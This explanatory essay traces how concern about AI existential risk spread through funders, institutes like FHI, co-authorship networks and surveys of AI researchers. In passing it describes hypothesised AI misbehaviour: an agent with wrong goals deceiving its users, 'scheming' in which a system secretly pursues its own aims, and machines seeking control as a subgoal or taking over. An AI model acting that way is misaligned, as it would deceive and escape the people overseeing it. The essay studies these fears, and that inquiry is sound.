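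The researchers found that effective altruists claimed the right to judge a cause without having trained in it. The many specialists in tropical medicine used the word "neglected" to distinguish some diseases from malaria, tuberculosis and HIV. Max Dalton, who had studied philosophy, politics and economics and later became director of the Centre for Effective Altruism, counted all of these diseases as neglected. One interviewee went through the founders of the movement's main causes and concluded that "everybody is self-taught".

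With AI, Open Philanthropy went further and decided that no established expertise existed. Taillandier and colleagues compare its approach to an investor backing a risky company on intuition. Open Philanthropy calls this "hits-based giving", which accepts many failures in return for a few very large successes. The comparison with tropical diseases shows that funders did not adopt their confidence in outsiders just to justify AI grants. The article is less reliable on funding figures, since it is the source of the mistaken $211 million total for CHAI.

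The interviews also show disagreement within the movement about AI. A researcher at Open Philanthropy described "a little bit of a disconnect" between ordinary members and leaders who had shifted their focus towards existential risk. An FHI fellow said the huge numbers of future people in longtermist calculations had made malaria and deworming look less important, and hoped this was not "the fad of a weird longtermist cult". Another interviewee still gave mostly to malaria charities and called such calculations "magic numbers".

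Two of the interviewees worked in computer science. A graduate student at first rejected the case for AI safety because it seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning, but changed his mind after thinking about the moral value of future people. A professor said he avoided the subject because he would lose his funding and be able to support fewer students.

### Karnofsky's refusal

The article's central case is Holden Karnofsky, who declined to recommend the Singularity Institute and later made AI risk a priority for the field's largest funder. Taillandier and colleagues date the refusal to 2011, but it came in stages. In June 2010, GiveWell published his view that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors (GiveWell 2010). He interviewed its staff in February 2011, and in May 2012 he explained at length why GiveWell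 did not plan to recommend it.

In the February interview, according to his notes, Karnofsky (2011) agreed that an AI with the wrong goals was an existential risk. He doubted that the institute had the right team, and complained that few impressive people explicitly endorsed it. The staff named Thiel and Tallinn as donors. Thiel had given $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 the institute had raised over the previous year. Tallinn had spent several days searching the Bay Area for someone with a good rebuttal, and had found nobody.

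Karnofsky said a conversation with Tallinn might help change his mind. In the exchange that followed, published by GiveWell (2011), Tallinn quoted a Google developer who had told an Oxford conference that people building AI should listen to Yudkowsky. The exchange did not change Karnofsky's mind, and he used it to develop an objection that became central to his refusal a year later.

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) distinguished two kinds of AI, tools and agents. Both calculate which action would best serve some aim. A tool then displays the answer, as Google Maps displays a route, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought developers could build very capable AI as a tool, which would have no reason to trick its users. The institute wanted to design an agent with safe goals. Karnofsky put the chance that such an agent would cause a catastrophe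 above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked its design.

He also thought the institute had achieved little, and that withholding money would probably do more for its mission than giving it. Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, read a draft and agreed with much of the criticism, especially about its past competence.

### What changed his mind

Karnofsky gives his own explanation in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a personal account from 2016. He first heard the argument in 2007 and could see its basic logic. But he assumed that any subject so important would have qualified experts, and that if they ignored the institute, they probably had strong counterarguments.

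That assumption weakened after he moved to San Francisco in 2013. Friends in machine learning gave him the impression that their colleagues had no particular answer to the argument and were either uninterested or worried about looking unserious. In January 2014 his team began a short investigation and talked to several senior computer scientists, including Stuart Russell and Thomas Dietterich. By June he was guessing that researchers had no good reason for their inaction, and he hoped to make the subject a priority.

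*Superintelligence* came out the following month, so it did not start his change of mind. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and thought its message was very similar to MIRI's long-standing one, but clearer. He expected AI researchers to ignore it or attack it. Its reception surprised him more than its contents. Public figures praised it, Russell agreed that giving machines the right goals was a real problem, and the critics' replies seemed weak. None of the AI researchers he read used his distinction between tools and agents. After FLI's conference in Puerto Rico, which his team attended, he concluded that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist.

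He also had technical reasons. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools. The workings of deep learning systems were also harder to inspect than he had expected.

Karnofsky knew that FLI's open letter did not endorse Bostrom's argument, but Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* treated the signatures as a reason for concern on either of two readings. If the signatories meant to support research on loss of control, the danger deserved to be taken more seriously. If they had signed without meaning this, they had not thought about the question, which was also worrying. This reasoning is flawed because inattention among experts can show that a subject needs money, but it is not evidence that machines are likely to escape control. And if both readings of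 the letter raise the estimate of the danger, that estimate should have been higher before anyone read the letter.

In May 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI would be a major priority that year. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would transform society as much as the industrial revolution within 20 years. His team had also looked for critics. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky reported that it asked 35 AI researchers outside its existing contacts for a conversation and spoke to 25, most of them senior. The team met fewer strong sceptics than it expected, but a few prominent researchers whom it thought might be very sceptical declined to talk, so the 25 may have been less sceptical than the field as a whole.

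### Argument or network?

Defenders of the institutes can point out that Karnofsky resisted the argument for about seven years, which would be unlikely if he had only wanted an excuse to join his friends. He heard it from people he found interesting and discussed it with a rich donor who tried to convince him, but still rejected it publicly. He changed his mind when his prediction about how researchers would receive Bostrom's book turned out to be wrong.

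But much of the evidence that influenced Karnofsky came through the network. Russell was already an adviser to CSER when they spoke, as GiveWell (2014) noted, and Tallinn had paid for the conference in Puerto Rico. Dario Amodei was one of two scientific advisers with whom Open Philanthropy regularly discussed AI. Karnofsky also took the praise for Bostrom's book as a sign of what informed people thought, although some of its admirers had ties to one another.

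He considered this possibility himself. In a 2016 post, when he was sharing a house with Nick Beckstead, formerly of FHI, he called his changing social circle a real but "relatively minor" influence. He also listed an "echo chamber" among his reservations about the new priority. But he counted his team's connections to effective altruists and AI researchers as an advantage, because they would help the team avoid mistakes.

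He concluded that nobody was an expert, and he knew of no one who had clearly thought more about the problem than Bostrom or the relevant staff at MIRI. As a result, the people asking for money became the closest thing to authorities on whether the subject deserved funding.

Karnofsky had accepted the argument's basic premise by 2011 at the latest, so calling him a convert to it is too simple. He later learned that respectable people would take the argument seriously and that its critics had less to say than he had assumed. The network gave him much of this information, but he was not yet a committed member when it began to persuade him. His account also cannot show what convinced Moskovitz and Tuna, who supplied the money.

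### Forums, forecasts, papers and prizes

Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, that had formed around AI existential risk by the early 2020s. They analyse four parts of it: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research papers, and prize competitions.

The paper begins with an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group on *Superintelligence* and follows forum debates about the future of AI. The student takes a job building language models to reduce the risks, and in the evenings reads safety papers posted on the same forums. Each part of the community can strengthen the others. Forecasts of rapid progress make a career in AI safety look urgent, career advice brings in people who write papers, and the papers give the forums something to discuss. Prizes attract newcomers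 to questions the community has already chosen. According to the paper, the money Bankman-Fried's FTX fund committed in 2022 also helped carry the ideas into the mainstream.

This explains how a belief can hold together and spread through companies, universities and governments, whether or not it is true. Ordinary sciences also have career advisers, forums and prizes. The researchers chose not to study rival communities in depth, so they cannot say whether this one is more closed than, for example, AI ethics.

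When someone posted the abstract on one of the forums the study describes, early comments were mostly complaints about the size of its paragraphs. Others in the movement answer criticism by pointing to its forecasts. A commenter under *The AI people have been right a lot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, once thought a forecast of AGI by 2047 was ludicrously optimistic, but now thinks the AI safety community was right about progress and, if anything, underestimated it. That record is a good reason to trust the community's forecasts more than its critics did in the 2010s, but it doesn't show that the community is right about whether people will lose control of AI.

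### FHI's freedom and its quarrel with Oxford

FHI tried to protect its researchers from most of the pressures of academic life. Ough, who interviewed Bostrom and many of his former colleagues, reports that the researchers did not have to teach and felt less and less pressure to publish in journals. Bostrom compared them to jewels that needed a setting with as few distractions as possible. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, said the philosophy faculty valued highly cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world".

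This freedom let a few people spend years on questions that no department would have paid them to study, but it also meant that fewer outsiders checked their answers. A brainstorming session in 2019 about what might end FHI produced a list of threats, which stayed in a private document. Someone at the session suggested that too much of FHI's research would stay in private documents, and ten colleagues voted for the suggestion.

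Many staff at the same session predicted trouble with the university. In late 2020 Oxford stopped FHI from hiring and raising money. FHI's staff blamed a slow and possibly resentful bureaucracy, and one administrator invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it had taken to make one approved grant available. The university's complaints included staff using Gmail instead of Outlook and travelling without risk assessments. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked at FHI, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".

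FHI asked Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, to press Oxford's vice-chancellor to give it more independence. Staff say this was badly received, and it did not win FHI that independence. Jan Kulveit, who led a Covid-19 forecasting project at FHI, was offered philanthropic money to expand it, but accepting the grant through the university proved too difficult.

FHI also had internal problems. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter saying that Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Cotton-Barratt did not send the letter to the faculty, but it reached them, and Bostrom thinks the letter set FHI back by about a year.

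In January 2023, after Bostrom's old email to the Extropians became public, Oxford suspended him and forbade him to contact his colleagues. That August, the university told him it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere. In March 2024, Lewis Hammond, a researcher, learned that FHI was closing when a university IT worker asked for his computer back. By Bostrom's account, Oxford said that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute and that the email had played no part in the closure.

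Most of Ough's account comes from the side of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). The faculty's chair declined to comment, and the university answered detailed questions with a general statement. Ough had also visited FHI as an admiring young reporter in the 2010s. He does include a critic, the former FHI research scholar Carla Cremer, who thinks a good part of its work was of low quality and perhaps harmful. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute disagrees, and says Bostrom and FHI backed up their fame with significant research.

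### Cremer and Kemp's paper

In late 2021 Cremer and Luke Kemp, then at CSER, published a paper criticising the methods of existential-risk research. They mainly criticised what they called the "techno-utopian approach", which draws on transhumanism, longtermism and utilitarianism. They reported losing sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors because of writing it. They published the 28th version, after comments from more than 20 reviewers. They had chosen about half of the reviewers because they expected them to disagree.

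Some reviewers told Cremer and Kemp that the approach they criticised did not exist or did not dominate the field. According to Cremer and Kemp, these reviewers then tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending funders who favoured the approach. Others, often senior scholars, said in private that criticising leading effective altruists might end their access to money from Open Philanthropy and similar sources. Many people thanked Cremer and Kemp but did not want to be associated with the arguments.

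Cremer and Kemp wrote that they did not know whether the fears were justified. They named no funder who had threatened anyone, and other reviewers had treated them well and improved the paper. But this kind of pressure can work without threats. If most of a field's money comes from a few funders, a researcher could lose a career by misjudging what they will tolerate, and staying quiet carries little risk.

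MacAskill replied that he was sorry the authors had worried about funding, and offered to pay for detailed criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. Other readers praised the offer. It would help critics who needed money, but one of the movement's leaders would still help decide who received it. The authors had asked for deeper changes, including breaking up the large funders, protecting whistle-blowers and giving ordinary members some control over how money is distributed.

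### The argument about insularity

The debate later widened from funders to the whole field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published after Open Philanthropy changed its name in November 2025, argues that AI safety researchers escaped the slowness of universities but also lost some of the safeguards universities provide. In 2026 other researchers studied the question using co-authorship data.

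Many researchers post their work online without waiting for peer review, and share houses, friends and partners with colleagues at companies and funders. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked colleagues outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places. One common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

The main defence of this arrangement is that it is faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that three months at the leading edge of AI was like three years elsewhere, so even a fast conference publishes too late. Peer review in computer science also works badly, and some overworked reviewers have ChatGPT do their reviews.

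A small group may be slow to notice its own errors. Transformer cites a paper that compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues aims of its own, with the ape-language studies of 50 years ago. The paper argues that in both cases, researchers who cared deeply about the result risked reading too much into what they saw. The paper treats the danger from AI as serious and calls for better evidence of it.

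People in an insular field can still disagree. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) conducted 17 interviews with AI safety experts and found more opposition to the field's standard views than expected. Many thought the main danger was AI with the wrong goals taking over, but they were divided on many other important questions.

Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, is also the main funder of Transformer, which disclosed this in the article. Transformer still published a long criticism of the network around Coefficient Giving, which is some evidence against the strongest fears Cremer and Kemp heard. However, a journalist criticising a whole field risks less than a junior researcher criticising the people who decide on grants.

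Transformer also interviewed a former OpenAI researcher, who said the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its dangers. Another former employee said staff avoided some projects because they expected trouble publishing them. If these accounts are typical, OpenAI discouraged its researchers from giving some warnings while its leaders warned of catastrophe in public. That would fit a company trying to control its public message better than one trying to spread as much fear as possible.

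### Memory, access and selection

Documents from the time can confirm some of these memories. Karnofsky recalled in 2016 that until about mid-2011 he had given his own objections little weight. The notes of his February 2011 interview support this, since he told the institute's staff that "my intuitions don't matter much". He is less certain about other things, such as why he started to study the institute more closely that year. Most of Ough's witnesses left no comparable record.

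The findings also depend on who agreed to talk. Oxford's administrators and some of the most sceptical AI researchers declined, and many who did talk asked for anonymity, so outsiders cannot check what they said or what they stood to lose. Taillandier's interviewees mostly came from the movements under study. Someone who read Bostrom in 2014, found the argument weak and went back to other work would probably not appear in any of these studies. Researchers can therefore use the interviews to learn what convinced the people who stayed, but not to estimate how often the argument failed to convince people.

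None of these witnesses says they took up the fear of AI for money, though few people would admit it if they had. They do report that money made people cautious. The professor avoided AI safety to keep his grants, and Cremer and Kemp's reviewers did not want to upset donors. People usually notice when they decide to keep quiet, but they may not notice jobs and friendships changing what they believe. The clearest reports of pressure from AI-risk funders also date from 2021, when the idea of AI risk had already been famous for years.

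## Co-authorship studies and surveys of researchers

Most people who gave interviews about AI existential risk had stayed in the field. Co-authorship records and surveys of authors at large AI conferences also cover researchers who never joined it.

### Safety and ethics researchers

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, measures how often AI safety researchers write papers with AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as bias in systems already in use. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. A language model then checked the matches, which left 6,442 papers.

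Each paper's score is the number of safety terms it matched divided by the total number of safety and ethics terms it matched. A paper with three safety terms and one ethics term would score 0.75. Only 609 papers scored between 0 and 1 and so counted as mixed, and the rest were split almost evenly between safety and ethics.

Homophily is the share of ties that join people of the same kind. It was 73.5% for safety researchers, 68.2% for ethics researchers and 83.1% overall. The overall figure can be higher than both of the others because a collaboration across the divide lowers each community's figure but counts only once in the total. For every 100 such collaborations, the percentages imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics:

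(277 + 214) ÷ (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%

Two groups of similar size that mixed at random would score about 50%, so the divide is real. But the three percentages are consistent only if the calculation assigns every author to one side or the other, or leaves out the mixed authors, who make up 51% of the 4,564 people in the network. The network includes only people with at least two papers.

Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the safety and ethics communities, and concluded that the connection was fragile. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this dependence on a few people comes from the general shape of the network rather than from a split between safety and ethics.

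The study gives some support to Ahmed and colleagues' description of a community with its own ways of working. But many safety papers deal with ordinary faults in software, and their authors may not fear extinction. The earliest papers in the data date from 2020, six years after *Superintelligence*, so the data can't distinguish someone who had worried about AI since the 1990s from someone who had entered the field through a recent fellowship.

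### Two hundred safety papers

In 2026, a group of social-science doctoral students looked further back, studying 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. They chose the papers by hand, starting from landmark works and checking their selection against four expert reading lists. The papers had 1,815 authors from 363 institutions.

The students gave each pair of authors on a paper a tie of strength 1/√(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of authors. The pair on a two-person paper gets a tie of 1, and each pair on a five-person paper gets 0.5. The students then calculated betweenness centrality, which measures how often a person lies on the shortest route between two others. Fewer than 10% of the authors had several affiliations, but they made up more than 60% of the top quarter by betweenness. Most of them had moved between universities and industry in mid-career.

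The students ranked institutions by eigenvector centrality, which is high for an institution with strong ties to other well-connected institutions. Elite universities ranked highest. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers but ranked much lower, because their staff wrote more often with one another.

This is some evidence against the idea that AI companies run the whole field. But one commenter pointed out that nonprofit fellowship programmes use mentors from other institutions, which may exaggerate the universities' role. The students replied that some fellows might also list the university where they are studying. Several commenters thought 200 papers were too few. Prolific authors have more chances to change employers and to connect other people, so moving between institutions may not itself make someone central.

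The choice of papers matters most for the question of where the concern originated. The students looked for works that practitioners regard as canonical, so their network shows whom the field accepts but not how many outsiders shared the concern.

### What conference authors answered

Surveys can reach those outsiders. The best-known series comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that grew out of the network of risk institutes. Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started the group in 2014, and MIRI housed it. In 2015, Musk's gift to FLI funded two MIRI projects, one of which was AI Impacts. A separate team, which also included people from FHI, ran a similar survey in 2019.

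All four surveys in the table asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents then assigned probabilities adding up to 100% to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The surveys gave human extinction as the example of an extremely bad outcome.

| Year | Authors invited | Took part | Response rate | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
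|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634, from two conferences | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| 2019 | 2,652, from two conferences | 524 | 20% | 2% |
| 2022 | About 4,300, from two conferences | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | About 20,000, from five conferences and a journal | 2,778 | About 14% | 5% |

In 2023 AI Impacts also asked about extinction directly, giving each person one of three wordings of the question. People given the first wording estimated the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

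Another version of the question asked about extinction caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. The median answer rose from 5% to 10%, although extinction from that one cause cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report a larger inconsistency about dates. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every human task by 2047, but they did not give the same chance for every human job until 2116. The 5% figure is therefore a rough sign of respondents' concern and does not measure the danger itself.

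Answers also depend on what other options people are given. When respondents rated eleven worrying scenarios, 86% thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe from a powerful system with badly set goals ranked seventh by the share who thought it deserved extreme concern. Of those asked, 55% thought other people's worries about future AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstanding the research.

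Other groups gave lower numbers. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study that asked about extinction from AI by 2100, but not disempowerment. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events.

### What wide sampling can correct

AI Impacts invited every recent author at a conference, so it could not pick people who already agreed with it. Its 2016 invitation did not mention the survey's topic. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) compares 406 respondents with 399 authors who did not reply and finds only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country. This comparison does not show whether worried researchers were more likely to answer.

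Thomas Dietterich, a prominent sceptic who had taken a grant from Musk's programme in 2015, declined to take the 2023 survey because of how it framed its questions, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many other sceptics did the same, the published percentages are too high.

In the 2023 survey, 58% of the 2,704 people who answered the question about long-run outcomes gave an extremely bad one at least a 5% chance. That is about 1,570 published AI researchers, many times the combined staff of FHI, MIRI, CSER and FLI. Even if everyone who ignored the invitation would have answered 0%, many researchers outside the institutes would still share the concern, though it would be a minority view.

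Even if everyone is invited to respond, AI Impacts' choice of questions and what respondents had already heard about AI risk could still affect the results. Even the first survey came more than a year after the Future of Life Institute's open letter.

The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023. Over the same years, while donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars, respondents' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%. The mean estimate fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023, despite the publicity that followed ChatGPT. If field-building changed researchers' minds, it seems to have persuaded them that the work was respectable without convincing them that disaster was more likely.

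### Asking what worries researchers most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), a team at University College London, object that AI Impacts treated researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that its wording left no room for other ways of thinking about risk. In June and July 2024, instead of asking for probabilities, the team asked people who had written AI papers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation.

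The 3.4% is a narrow count. Some answers in two other categories, alignment and control (4.0%) and the loss of human agency (1.0%), express much the same fear as the AI risk narrative. The combined share for all three is at most 8.4%, because one answer could fall into several categories.

The result is also compatible with the median estimate from AI Impacts of a 5% chance of extinction. Someone can accept that estimate and still worry most about false information, which is already a problem. The London survey measures priorities, and the risk institutes' priorities are unusual among AI researchers.

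The survey's sample is larger than the AI Impacts sample but probably no more representative. The team reports a 7.6% response rate, which counts everyone who began the survey. The analysis includes 4,260 people, or 4.3% of the 99,516 invited.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose three areas of concern for the five years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, but such a short period leaves out much of what people fear from superintelligence. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced AI development. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic. The two surveys asked different questions, so opinion may have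 moved less than the figures suggest.

In late 2026, the 2023 survey was still the standard comparison for estimates of the probability of extinction. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the survey's results with the answers of 241 language models. The models cannot count as independent opinion, because they learned from text that includes decades of argument about AI risk. The surveyed researchers answered before three years of very fast progress in AI.

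### Opinion inside the circle

In February 2026, 59 people at the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, allowed the organisers to publish their estimates. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among conference authors in 2023.

The comparison is imperfect because the summit's question set a deadline and did not limit the cause to AI, but the gap is probably real. People who think the danger is small rarely choose careers reducing it, and the organisers invited people already concerned about existential risk. Self-selection can produce even higher figures. The audience at a public Harvard event on the subject gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before the speakers began.

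One attendee objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their views and recommended memos by some of the most influential attendees, then presented the survey answers as what leaders in AI safety think. An organiser replied that many attendees probably completed the survey before reading the memos.

The leaders' views also differed from those critics attribute to them. When asked where the field should put more effort, 43 of the 59 chose the danger of people using AI to seize power. On average, they leaned slightly against putting more effort into the danger of AI itself taking over, the fear the institutes became famous for.

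### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio were already established researchers before donors spent much on AI risk, so a wish for grants or jobs cannot easily explain why they began to warn about extinction in 2023.

Hinton left Google that May so that he could speak freely. He told The New York Times that he had once thought machines more intelligent than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer thought so. One reason was that a large language model had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain but stored far more facts, so its way of learning might be better. Another was that identical copies of a model can each learn something different and then share it all at once, which people cannot do.

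These reasons came from his own work on neural networks and computer hardware. But his reason for expecting harm was essentially Omohundro's argument that a machine setting its own subgoals would find that gaining control helps with almost any goal.

Hinton had also met Bostrom, and The New Yorker described a conversation between them in 2015. Hinton said he did not expect human-level AI before 2070 and feared that governments would use it to terrorise people. He had therefore encountered the idea of existential risk from AI at least eight years before he took it up in public. In between, he changed his estimate of how soon human-level AI would arrive.

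Bengio's views changed after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. He signed FLI's call for a moratorium in March 2023, and in July he told a US Senate committee that he had once expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but now thought it could come within years or decades. He too already knew the argument, since he and Hinton had both signed the 2015 open letter, and in 2019 he had recommended Stuart Russell's book on the control of AI as essential reading.

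Bengio also had some ties to the donors. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $2.4 million for safety research in Montreal, two-thirds of it to him and his colleagues. He remained publicly unalarmed for more than five years after that grant, so it is a poor explanation for his change of mind. Tallinn, FLI and Open Philanthropy later helped to fund LawZero, the safety nonprofit he founded in 2025, but he had already begun his warnings by then.

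*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Bengio's 2023 estimate of a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Hinton at 10–20% and LeCun at less than 0.01%. LeCun had the same expertise and had signed the same letter, so neither expertise nor contact with the network was enough to produce the fear.

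Hinton and Bengio are good evidence that eminent scientists could come to this view without the donors' money. Unlike Wiener, whom later writers may have taken as an example of someone who reached it in isolation, they got an argument from the institutes and their allies, and they began to act on it when the machines improved.

### Estimates from before the large gifts

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups conducted in 2012 and 2013, before the large donations and the publication of *Superintelligence*. Of the 549 people invited, 170 replied. Participants in conferences on AGI gave an extremely bad long-run outcome an average chance of 24%, while the 29 respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors gave it 8%.

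In 2023 the average among conference authors was 9%. The baseline is weak because it rests on only 29 answers, and the two groups differ. Even so, the figures do not suggest that a decade of grants made AI researchers more afraid. This counts against the theory that donors manufactured the concern, at least among scientists. It is also a problem for the institutes' defenders, since a persuasive argument with ten years of publicity might have been expected to raise the average.

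A smaller survey of 111 AI professionals comes closer than a stable average to showing where each person got the idea, because it tested whether they knew the institutes' arguments. About 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the institutes' term for the tendency Omohundro described. Many of these people must have become concerned without studying the detailed argument, perhaps through their own work or a simpler version they heard from colleagues and the news.
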